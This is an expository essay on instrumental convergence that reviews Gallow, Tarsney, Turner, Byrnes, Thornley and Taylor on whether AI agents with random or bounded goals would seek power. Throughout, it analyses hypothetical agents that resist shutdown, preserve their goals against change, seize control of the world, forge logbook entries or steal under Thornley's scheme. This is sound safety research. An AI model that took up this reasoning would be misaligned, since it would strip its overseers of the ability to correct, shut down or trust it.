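Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that if nobody designs Sia's desires, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desire functions. The draw has to meet three conditions:

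- Every world has the same expected value, μ.
- The value of a world is as likely to be above μ by a given amount as below it by that amount.
- The values of different worlds are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

This is one choice of measure among many, though Gallow thinks it is the most natural one.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes whether power would be useful to Sia from whether Sia has good reason to pursue it, since pursuing it has downsides. Some people reply that the downsides would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about Sia's desires. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, building up resources first just delays the milk.

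Sia's choice depends a lot on how much information a world contains. In what Gallow calls a small-world decision, at least two acts could lead to the same world. In a grand-world decision, every world includes the act that Sia chose, so no two acts can lead to the same world. Suppose that for each world Sia has an act that is certain to bring it about, and that one further act might bring about any of them. In the small-world version, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, because Sia can choose the act that is certain to bring about a favourite world. In a grand-world version, Sia might enjoy not knowing what will happen and choose the uncertain act for that reason.

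Gallow mostly uses grand worlds, because real agents can care about what they do as well as what results from it. An agent that wants to calculate pi might have to stop calculating to repurpose humanity's atoms, and we can't assume it wouldn't mind the interruption.

### Which act comes out best?

According to Gallow's Proposition 3, if two acts have different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because every desire function has a mirror image, in which a world that scored μ + x scores μ − x instead. The mirror image reverses Sia's preference between the two acts, and Gallow's conditions make it just as probable as the original.

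It follows that no single act can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being Sia's favourite, since it has to beat every alternative and has only an even chance against any one of them. With three or more acts, though, some can be more likely favourites than others. Proposition 4 identifies them, on the further assumption that the value of every world follows the same normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. Sia's expected utility for act A is an average of the values of the worlds A could lead to, weighted by their probabilities, P(W). We don't know Sia's desires, so we don't know this average either, and our uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of

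σ × √(sum of P(W)² over all worlds)

The square root is 1 if the act is certain to lead to one world, 0.71 if it leads to one of two equally likely worlds, and 0.5 if it leads to one of four. When an act could lead to many worlds, the ones Sia likes and the ones it dislikes tend to cancel out, so the act is usually mediocre. An act whose result is certain is more likely to be the best available and also more likely to be the worst, but a rational agent avoids the worst. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

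Gallow illustrates this with three acts that Sia chooses with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so the bias is fairly small in this example. Acts with one, two and four equally likely results, respectively, give these figures.

Sia's choice can differ more from a random pick when there are more acts. By Proposition 5, Sia chooses each of n acts in a grand-world decision with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. An act gets close to this minimum if it leaves so much to chance that its expected utility is always about μ. It is then the best act only if all n − 1 alternatives have expected utilities below μ, and each does half the time. With ten acts the minimum is about 0.2 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if Sia picked at random.

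### Later choices

Most real decisions lead to further decisions. Gallow considers two kinds of agent that plan ahead. A resolute agent chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A sophisticated agent works out what it would choose later and takes that as given when deciding what to do now.

The difference shows up in a puzzle about a predictor that is never wrong. Sia wants only paperclips, and it has already received 100 of them if the predictor foresaw that it would hand one back tomorrow. Today it can pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. A sophisticated Sia pays, because it knows that after learning the prediction it would see no reason to hand one back, and the predictor would have foreseen this and given it nothing. It ends up with 9 paperclips. A resolute Sia doesn't pay the 90, hands back one paperclip as planned, and ends up with 99. (Gallow assumes here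 that Sia chooses whichever act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen.)

Both kinds of agent tend to choose acts that give them more choices later, as in the theorems about permuted reward functions. If somebody offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days, and taking one ends the game, Sia waits on the first day 90 per cent of the time.

A bias towards keeping its desires arises in much the same way. Suppose Sia will choose between a and b tomorrow, but can change its desires today so that it is sure to choose a. If it makes the change, it gets a world with changed desires and a. If it doesn't, it can choose the one it prefers of two worlds with unchanged desires, one with a and one with b. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two in three chance that the best one has unchanged desires.

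### Why Gallow doesn't expect extinction

Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, having more choices later, and preserving desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and he doesn't think any of the three biases he does find makes human extinction likely.

The bias favors plans that make the whole of history more predictable, so it doesn't necessarily give Sia a reason to kill everyone, even if a world without people might be more predictable. A plan to kill everyone may depend at each stage on how people respond, which may be unpredictable. Improving its own intelligence could also leave more to chance, because Sia doesn't know what it would choose afterwards.

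The bias towards more choices has a similar problem, since other agents force Sia to make decisions it wouldn't face in an empty world. It also isn't a bias towards staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With at most two rounds, two of the three possible plans begin with roulette, and a resolute Sia with normally distributed desires plays the first round about 64 per cent of the time. With more rounds, it is even more likely to play.

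Gallow's example works only because the safe option ends the game. An agent that stays alive usually has more choices left than one that risks its life, so in practice a bias towards having more choices may often favour survival. The example shows that this bias can fail to favour survival, but not how often that happens.

Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Sia might stop people from shutting it down to change its desires, which could give it a reason to see them as a threat. But people might also help to satisfy those desires, and other biases might matter more in a real decision. Gallow also points out that something can become more likely and still be unlikely. If you ask people to pick a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either.

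### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis is about means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take the means to the goals it has at the time.

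One example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a piece of cake on Tuesday. Turning it down isn't a failure to pursue her goal, because she no longer has that goal. She doesn't fail to pursue it on Monday night either, because there is no cake to eat then.

An obvious objection is that the agent's mistake was to abandon its goal in the first place. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic argues that pressing the button is a necessary means to getting a blue wall, so Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it. The paper calls this the delay objection and answers that means-rationality allows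 an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal, provided it will no longer have the goal when it fails. The critic responds that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not she still has the goal when the wall stays unpainted.

The critic is right about the kind of agent that Gallow and Tarsney describe. Such an agent uses its present desires to rank whole futures, including those in which its desires change. If Marian currently ranks a blue wall above an unpainted one, and pressing the button has no downside for her, then not pressing it is the worse option by her own ranking. An agent could instead judge each future moment by the goal it will have then. As another commenter pointed out, such an agent would want to give itself very easy goals.

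Southan replied that the paper makes no prediction about what agents will do. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, and that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons. He claims only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a goal. One commenter objected that people wouldn't normally call something a goal if the agent doesn't care whether it's accomplished. AIs might be safer if they didn't mind losing their goals, but Southan said he hadn't thought about how to build them that way.

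### Single plans and kinds of plan

In the online discussion of Gallow's draft, a commenter raised another objection, which applies to his whole approach. The commenter argued that the model behind Proposition 3 is too simple to let Sia improve its position for later, which is what instrumental convergence is about. The commenter proposed a model with a million time steps and a world described by a thousand numbers. The agent can make small changes to these numbers, or first acquire technology and resources that let it make bigger changes. The commenter expected most random utility functions to favour acquiring the technology and resources early.

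Gallow replied that his results apply to every decision, including this one if Sia is resolute. More plans might begin with a step that increases Sia's power, which would favour taking that step, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which would count against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

The commenter replied that Proposition 3 compares individual plans, but the question is about kinds of plan. Sia is as likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes as one that improves technology once and then makes 999,999 bigger changes. But almost all the plans that are best for some utility function could still begin by improving technology.

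This distinction also matters for the main argument, because many different plans could end in human extinction. Even if no single plan is more than 50 per cent likely, the agent could still be more likely than not to choose one of the deadly ones. But how likely it is to choose a given kind of plan depends on what its random desires are about.

Suppose an agent has three turns to move a dial that starts at 0. It can move the dial by −1, 0 or +1 on each turn, so it can finish at any whole number from −3 to 3. Or it can spend the first turn fitting a gear, then move the dial by −3, 0 or +3 on the second turn and by −1, 0 or +1 on the third, so it can finish at any whole number from −4 to 4. There are 27 possible sequences of moves without the gear and 9 with it.

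| What the agent's desires are about | Chance that it fits the gear |
|---|---|
| Each complete sequence of moves, valued independently | 25% |
| Each final position, valued independently | 61% |
| Getting the dial as far to one side as possible | 100% |

The first row corresponds to Gallow's grand worlds. All 36 sequences are equally likely to be the best, and only a quarter of them use the gear. In the second row, the agent's favourite position is −4 or 4 two times in nine, and it then needs the gear. Otherwise it can reach its favourite with or without the gear, so it fits the gear half the time. In the third row, it always needs the gear.

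The gear makes the agent better at moving the dial, but Gallow's conditions don't favour fitting it, so the commenter's objection works only if we change those conditions. Others in the discussion proposed changing them because they thought an agent would value similar worlds similarly. When critics doubted his distribution, Gallow asked which one they would use instead.

### Tarsney's decision trees

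Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others chance determines it, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, and so determines a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

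The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes produces a function that is just as likely. It is regular, so it doesn't rule out any range of utilities. And it gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally, because the agent would then have no goal to pursue. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent.

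He then defines three grades of convergence for a choice between two positions. If power is weakly convergent, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one. If power is strictly convergent, the agent is more likely to choose it, and if power is absolutely convergent, it does so with probability 1. Each claim has to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. Which grade applies depends on how we define "more powerful":

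| Position X gives more power than Y if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and others besides | Strict |
| X extends Y's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| X offers a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries, and others besides | Weak |
| X extends a relabelled copy of Y's range in every direction | Strict |

Relabelling means swapping outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues swap states. If the agent cares only about the final position, fitting the gear increases power under the first definition, because it makes positions 4 and −4 available without ruling out any others.

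Tarsney uses the first two definitions to defend some items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. If the agent could get that same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power as death, and usually more. Free information can't reduce an agent's power either, because the agent could ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may come close to extending an agent's range in every direction. An agent may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position.

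Tarsney acknowledges that these comparisons are idealised. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, so one option rarely offers everything another does.

### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do.

A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. Suppose friends will pick one of four restaurants by lottery, and an agent can influence the lottery in one of two ways. It can veto one restaurant, which leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance. Or it can boost one restaurant, which gives it a 1/2 chance and each of the others 1/6.

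An agent that values three of the restaurants at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1, to the boost, which gives it 5/6. An agent that values one restaurant at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2, to the veto, which gives it 1/3. So even if we have no idea which restaurants an agent likes, we need to know how many it likes to predict its choice. Tarsney's conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents like three restaurants and others in which nearly all like only one, so they don't settle which option random agents in general would prefer.

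The problem becomes less serious as an agent gets closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, so an agent with a good chance of getting it will be tempted by it, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to sacrifice a great deal. If there are many powerful agents and none can hope to dominate, seeking power is riskier and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet life. Tarsney's theorems then predict much less, so they are most useful when something close to P5 is already true.

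An agent can gain power without taking it from anybody. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with any suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks agents must be at least partly rivals for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open when seeking power becomes an attempt to disempower others.

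### What divides Gallow and Tarsney

Gallow and Tarsney agree that an agent with random desires tends to favour positions with more choices, other things being equal, but that this isn't enough to show that advanced AI would be catastrophic. Neither argues that real AI systems will have random desires, and Gallow thinks that finding out what they will want requires empirical work.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree because they make different assumptions about whether an agent can reach the same outcome in different ways. Tarsney's defence of survival requires that an agent could stay alive, do nothing and get the same lottery as if it were dead. This is impossible in Gallow's grand worlds, because a world where Sia is alive and idle is different from one where Sia is dead, and Sia's desires about the two are unrelated.

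Tarsney suspects that agents with preferences about their own actions might still tend to seek power, since a random agent is as likely to enjoy seeking it as to dislike it. This is correct if we add the agent's feelings about an action to the value it gives the outcome. An agent that cared about the dial's final position, and also had a random like or dislike of fitting gears, would still fit the gear more than half the time. Gallow instead gives each combination of action and outcome an independent value, so we can't infer how much Sia would like finishing at 2 with the gear from how much it likes finishing at 2 without it.

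## Does it matter whether a goal concerns states, histories or actions?

P1 limits an agent's goal to world-states, and the dial and its gear have already shown that this limit matters. When Turner extended his theorems beyond Markov decision processes, he similarly found that the tendency to keep options open can be very strong, moderate or absent, depending on what the utility function ranks.

### Turner's three kinds of utility function

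Turner compared utility functions over states, over observation histories and over action-observation histories. An observation history is everything the agent sees, in order. An action-observation history also includes everything it does. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning that its later actions have no effect.

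A smaller version has two lights, both initially off, and an agent that makes three button presses. Button 1 switches light 1 on or off, and button 2 does the same for light 2. If the agent presses button 1 first, light 1 comes on and the panel permanently stops working, but the panel keeps working if the agent presses button 2 first.

If the agent presses button 1 first, it sees light 1 on at every step, whatever it presses next. If it presses button 2 first, it has two working presses left and can produce four different observation histories. If it ranks these five histories at random, its favourite is one of those four with probability 4/5.

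Suppose the agent ranks action-observation histories. Pressing 1, 1, 2 is then a different outcome from pressing 1, 2, 2, even though the lights behave identically. Four sequences begin with button 1 and four with button 2, so each first move is best half the time.

Goals about final states give an intermediate result. After three presses, exactly one light is on. It can be either light if the panel works, but it must be light 1 if the panel is broken. If the state also includes whether the panel works, there are three possible final states, and the agent must survive to reach two of them.

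| What the agent ranks at random | Chance that survival is best, 3 steps | Chance that survival is best, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Final states | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Observation histories | 4/5 | almost 1 |
| Action-observation histories | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With 50 steps, the fatal move is best for only about one in 560 trillion random rankings of observation histories. The figure for final states stays the same however long the agent acts, because two lights have only a few arrangements. Turner concluded that a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a random reward function over states. For action-observation histories, he expected the best behaviour to look like random twitching.

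The even split in the last row depends on counting the presses an agent makes after the fatal move, even though they have no effect. Counting them makes sense if the agent keeps running without influence, like a program cut off from its network. But if the fatal move destroys the agent, it presses nothing afterwards. Only one action sequence then follows the fatal move, compared with four that follow survival, and the chance that survival is best goes back up to 4/5. This is the bias towards having more choices later that Gallow found in his grand worlds.

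The tendency to survive also depends on how much detail a world-state includes. If the laws of physics never turn two different pasts into the same present, a complete microscopic description of the world contains traces of every button the agent pressed. The four sequences that begin with button 1 would then end in four different states, and a random ranking of states would favour neither first move. So the tendency appears only if the states are coarse enough to leave out how the agent got there.

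### Real goals have structure

One reply is that nobody's goal is a random ranking of action sequences. Someone who wants light 2 on doesn't normally care which dead buttons they pressed. If the agent is indifferent between presses that do nothing, the four fatal sequences count as one outcome, and survival is again best with probability 4/5. Convergence returns to the extent that a goal treats different ways of getting the same result as equally good, and most goals people can put into words do so in part.

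A random ranking would also be hard to store. An agent with two possible moves at each of 300 steps has about 10⁹⁰ action sequences to rank, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One critic used a similar point to argue that the systems people build will be closer to having goals about states. But aimless behaviour doesn't always require storing so much. As the AI researcher Rohin Shah replied, a robot could just twitch at random.

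Structure doesn't always restore convergence, either. Imagine an agent that wants each action it takes to be one its supervisor would approve of at the time. This goal is simple and far from random, but having more options tomorrow gives the agent no reason to do something today that the supervisor would reject. We need to know what kind of structure a goal has before we can tell whether the agent will seek power.

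### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Coherence arguments are one reason to expect agents to have goals about states. These arguments are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose things it values. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described a restaurant customer who will pay a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, and another cent to swap back. After 100 swaps, the customer is a dollar poorer and has the same kind of pizza as at the start. An agent that avoids all such losses behaves as if it were maximising a utility function.

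In 2018, Shah argued that this doesn't show that the agent is goal-directed. Any system, even one that only twitches, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history it actually produced and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise argues that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rate its own history above all others. Even the restaurant customer may be coherent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that the customer might not care about pizza and might be paying for the enjoyment of making the waiter run back and forth.

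If the construction gives reward step by step, the reward has to stop permanently as soon as the system departs from its usual behaviour. Otherwise the system might do better by departing once to avoid an early end and collecting more reward later.

Shah's argument removes one reason for thinking that capable agents must have goals about states. It also shows that P1 would be empty if it allowed target sets of histories, because any behaviour fits some such set. P1 makes predictions only because it restricts goals to states, and coherence can't justify that restriction. Shah accepted that maximising expected utility is a substantive claim if we also know what the agent would have done in other circumstances. He still thought that coherence arguments imply no danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

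A LessWrong reply, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important link between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence still pushes agents toward goal-directed behavior. Economic pressure may do so too, because people will pay for systems that get results. These are reasons to expect some goals about states, but they don't show that a capable agent can't have other goals too.

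### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states from all other preferences. An agent with only preferences about future states chooses between plans by comparing how the world will be after each plan is finished, or long after. Other preferences can depend on anything, including what happens while the agent carries out the plan. People have both kinds. For example, someone may want to own a house in ten years and also want to avoid lying to the seller.

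He illustrates the difference with two things we could want from an AI. "Humans will eventually wind up in control" is about a future state, while "humans will remain in control" is about the whole period. Suppose one plan makes a million paperclips by taking power from everybody for a century and then giving it back. Another makes 900,000 and leaves people in charge throughout. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips and who is in control at the end prefers the first plan. An agent that gives enough weight to people remaining in control prefers the second. ("Remain in control" is what planning researchers would call a maintenance goal.)

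Byrnes proposed a paperclip maker that scores each plan on how many paperclips it produces and how well it fits the idea of humans remaining in control. Such an agent could still invent things and plan years ahead. He was trying to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people switch it off or change its goals, and he doubted that preferences about future states alone could achieve this.

The distinction between states and histories isn't always sharp. One commenter pointed out that states contain records. If a logbook records everything that happens, a preference about the past can be restated as a preference about what the logbook will contain. Byrnes replied that it depends on whether the agent can tamper with the logbook. If it can, it will forge the entries, as you would expect from an agent that cares only about the final state. If it can't, it makes more sense to describe the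 agent as caring about history.

He also thinks the difference is one of degree. An agent that optimises the state of the world in ten years would almost certainly seek power, while one that optimises the next five seconds and then gets new preferences would look much less like a power-seeker.

None of this is enough to make the paperclip maker safe. Another commenter warned that if the agent's idea of "humans in control" has flaws, the agent will find them and turn the universe into paperclips anyway. Byrnes accepts that this is a serious problem, especially in strange situations where the idea breaks down, and he doesn't claim to have solved it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that self-preservation can conflict with an agent's other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, so its behavior depends on the weight of each goal.

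### Would only preferences about the future last?

An agent that starts out caring about both results and how it achieves them might end up caring only about results. An agent that cares only about results has more plans to choose from, so it might outcompete one with mixed preferences. Byrnes answers that humans have mixed preferences and still invented rocket engines. That shows mixed agents can be very capable, but not that they would outcompete agents that care only about results.

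Another worry is that the agent might drop its other preferences after thinking about them, or fail to pass them on. In a 2025 discussion of Byrnes's views, a commenter compared an AI that doesn't want to commit murder itself with one that wants more people to be alive. The second AI has a reason to give any successor it builds the same preference, but the first doesn't, because a murder by its successor wouldn't be its own. The commenter likened the first AI's preference to disgust at picking up insects, which doesn't stop you from getting someone else to do it.

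Another participant thought disgust was a poor comparison. He argued that a person of real integrity, asked to build a successor with integrity, would try to do it properly and wouldn't look for loopholes. He also found it odd to endorse a rule for yourself without passing it on, since your future self is a kind of successor. The commenter replied that this assumes somebody has already given the AI a form of integrity that survives as it gains intelligence and options, and that nobody knows how to do this.

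Byrnes's example of people remaining in control avoids part of this problem. It is a preference about the world over time that doesn't mention who acts, so an agent that has it would want its successors to have it too. The commenter agreed that such goals hold up well when an agent changes itself or builds a successor. The worry about successors therefore applies mainly to rules about the agent's own conduct. A rule that protects people at every moment could last if the agent understood it correctly to begin with.

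### Does Yudkowsky assume P1?

In the same discussion, the commenter objected to Byrnes's claim that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect superintelligences to care only about the distant future, at least as a strong default. He called this a straw man and said that nothing Byrnes cited supported it. He pointed out that rational people sometimes spend money on theme parks even though they could have saved it for something else.

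Byrnes pointed to Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on coherence, which discusses agents that visibly act against their own interests. Observers can't recognise such a mistake unless they assume something about what the agent wants. So either Yudkowsky was assuming preferences about future states without saying so, or the essay was full of errors.

The commenter replied that Yudkowsky usually makes clear what each agent wants. The hospital administrator in the essay cares only about the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also writes that it isn't mathematically improper to value how you feel while making a decision, and that preference isn't about the distant future. A second critic said that Yudkowsky expects smart AIs to have utility functions over whole histories of the universe. This critic also challenged Byrnes to write down a utility function with the properties he wanted, and suspected it would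 be too complicated for an AI to learn.

Byrnes wasn't persuaded, but he added a caveat and changed his question to why *someone* might expect purely future-directed preferences. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly about utility functions, but hadn't applied that answer to the rest of his thinking about AI risk.

The passages quoted in the exchange support the critics' reading of what Yudkowsky explicitly holds. But if his agents can care about whole histories, P1 states his argument too narrowly. He needs a weaker premise, that the agent cares enough about results that what it gains by using up what people need outweighs anything it dislikes about doing so. Such an agent could still cause disaster, but the fact that an agent is coherent doesn't establish that it cares about results this much.

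### Thornley's agents without a preferred lifespan

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a goal that isn't a target set. It grew out of a theorem he published in 2024. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent will stop people from pressing its off button if it expects to do better by staying on. One condition is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did to the button.

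Thorstad thinks an agent that respects human wishes would violate this condition once somebody had asked it to shut down. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when told to. The request is also evidence that staying on could do harm. But his reply depends on the agent caring about people's wishes or about harm, and Thornley doubts we can reliably train an AI to care about either. What counts as resisting shutdown depends on complicated human judgments, since an agent is allowed to avoid shutdown by pleasing its user but not by manipulating them.

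In 2025, Thornley defended a simpler condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the agent's history up to the moment it is shut down. The agent can prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but never to one of a different length. It chooses at random between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the agent prefers six paperclips in a two-day life to five in a two-day life, but has no preference between either of these and 50 paperclips in a three-day life. No utility function can represent this, because the three-day life would need the same utility as both two-day lives, whose utilities differ. We also can't draw a line between success and failure without ranking lives of different lengths.

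In practice an agent is never certain how long it will run, so it chooses between plans that each give some probability to every length. Thornley argues that a competent agent that satisfies POST won't pay to shift probability from one length to another. In one of his examples, resisting shutdown costs a paperclip but probably gains the agent an extra day:

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
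|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90%) | 3 paperclips (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10%) | 2 paperclips (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in each case, so the agent lets people switch it off. With some further conditions, it behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. It can still make long-term investments, because they yield more in the longer lifespans.

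There are exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only off button because that is the most convenient site, so Thornley recommends having several off switches. The agent might also build other agents that don't share its attitude to shutdown, but Thornley argues that it would be easier for the agent to copy itself than to train a different kind of agent.

Ignoring the length of its life can also make the agent less useful, which Thorstad calls a high "safety tax". He discusses experiments in which researchers, including Thornley, trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. Some could press a button to get more time, but the training made them choose at random between short and long games, even when a long game offered far more coins. Under Thornley's theory, an agent chooses at random only when it is certain of the lengths, and he doesn't expect such certainty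 outside training. But his own example of theft shows a similar problem. An agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99 per cent chance. If it survives, it earns another $100. Working brings in about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but the agent steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether its life is short or long.

The theft also shows why the proposal doesn't ensure human survival. POST removes one of the agent's reasons to harm people, which is to stop them from switching it off. The agent wouldn't kill everyone to avoid shutdown if doing so left it with one fewer paperclip at every length, but nothing in POST would stop it if doing so gained it a paperclip at every length. P2 and P3 can both be true of such an agent.

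POST instead makes P5 less likely to be true, because people can interrupt an agent that doesn't defend itself. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down when it behaves badly and retraining it. That works for a theft, but if the agent's plan would kill people, someone has to notice while there are still people alive to send the shutdown signal.

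## How powerful must the agent be, and how demanding its goal?

P4 and P5 are matters of degree. An agent may want a little more of something without wanting it enough to kill for it, and it may be able to defeat a company's security team but not humanity. The two premises also affect each other, because an agent with more to gain will accept worse odds.

### How much is left to gain

The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is open-ended, since one more paperclip always improves the agent's score. Bostrom's argument about the agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips also applies to a bounded goal, such as making ten paperclips, even though that goal looks much safer. He calls the result "infrastructure profusion", according to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book.

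The reasoning is sound for an agent that wants nothing else, but the gains are tiny. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it has ten paperclips. A vast checking project that raised this to 99.999 per cent would be worth

0.99999 − 0.999 = 0.00099

or about a thousandth of the goal's value. If the agent has any other concern that the project would damage by more than that, it stops. Even perfect certainty would add only 0.001, so a fixed cost of 0.002 rules out every further project, however large.

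But a drawback deters the agent only if it is bad by the agent's own standards. If the agent cares only about the ten paperclips, then using electricity or ending human lives doesn't count against a project, and the agent holds back only when a project puts the paperclips at risk, which could happen if people resist. Suppose the agent can either leave people alone or try to seize control of the world first, and that if the attempt fails, people switch it off and destroy its work. The table shows how likely the attempt must be to succeed before it is worth making.

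| Goal | Leaving people alone | After seizing control | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 1 million paperclips | 10²⁰ paperclips | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Ten paperclips | 99.9% sure of ten | 99.999% sure of ten | 99.9% |
| Milk as soon as possible | milk in 20 minutes | milk in a few years | no chance is high enough |

A bounded goal therefore raises the power an agent needs before it becomes dangerous, but it gives no protection against an agent so powerful that it could seize control without risk. A bounded goal can also be enormous. A target of 10²⁸ one-gram paperclips is bounded, but the paperclips would weigh more than the Earth.

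The last row is Gallow's example of getting a quart of milk as soon as possible. If the trip takes 20 minutes, no preparation can save more than 20 minutes, so seizing control first would waste time. Quick preparations might still save time, such as turning all the traffic lights green, and an agent in a hurry might drive dangerously. The example also depends on the errand being short. If an agent had to get milk to Mars as soon as possible, preparation might save months, so it might begin by taking over a rocket factory.

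Gallow's goal also doesn't specify what happens after the delivery. An agent that wasn't quite sure the milk had arrived could then start checking, like the agent with ten paperclips. A deadline works better. If the goal is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, the agent gains nothing by checking after that, because it is too late to correct a mistake.

Grace argues that drastic changes to the world are worthwhile only for an agent that gives enough weight to the distant future. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. She notes that people often have goals years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so they may not pay much for machines that plan that far. She is unsure whether training a system on short-term goals could give it long-term ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and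 Security* (2025) describes myopic training as a way to make this less likely. Developers never update the system on results that come after a set time, so training gives the system no incentive to develop elaborate long-term plans.

### Settling for good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility passes some threshold. If the threshold were 0.99, the agent with ten paperclips could stop once it was 99 per cent sure it had them. But a plan that kills everyone could also pass, and the agent's goal gives it no reason to reject that plan. Which plan a satisficer chooses depends on how it searches. If it starts with the simplest plans, it will probably find a harmless one, but if it picks at random from all the plans that pass, it may choose a harmful one.

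A satisficer could also meet its goal by building a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. The post announces Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers*, which tries to avoid the problem.

A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as the probability that a human would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to some share q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. If q is 1, the agent imitates the distribution. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximiser restricted to actions that the distribution allows.

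A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large. With q = 0.01, the limit is 100 times. Taylor's example is an agent that has to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in a million of the plans a human trader might follow would crash the market, and that this plan earns the most. A maximiser is certain to choose it, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 chooses it one time in 10,000.

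This also limits optimisation power in Yudkowsky's sense, if we use the trusted distribution as the baseline. Everything the quantiliser does is in the top 1 per cent of that distribution, which is at least 6.6 bits. But it reaches 20 bits, a result as rare as one exact setting of 20 switches, only about once in 10,000 attempts. Building a maximiser would presumably be a rare choice in the trusted distribution too, so the quantiliser would seldom do it.

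The limit of 100 times is only useful if the trusted distribution is very safe. If one trading plan in a hundred causes a crash and those plans earn the most, the quantiliser chooses only those plans. The risk also accumulates, so an agent that makes 10,000 independent decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

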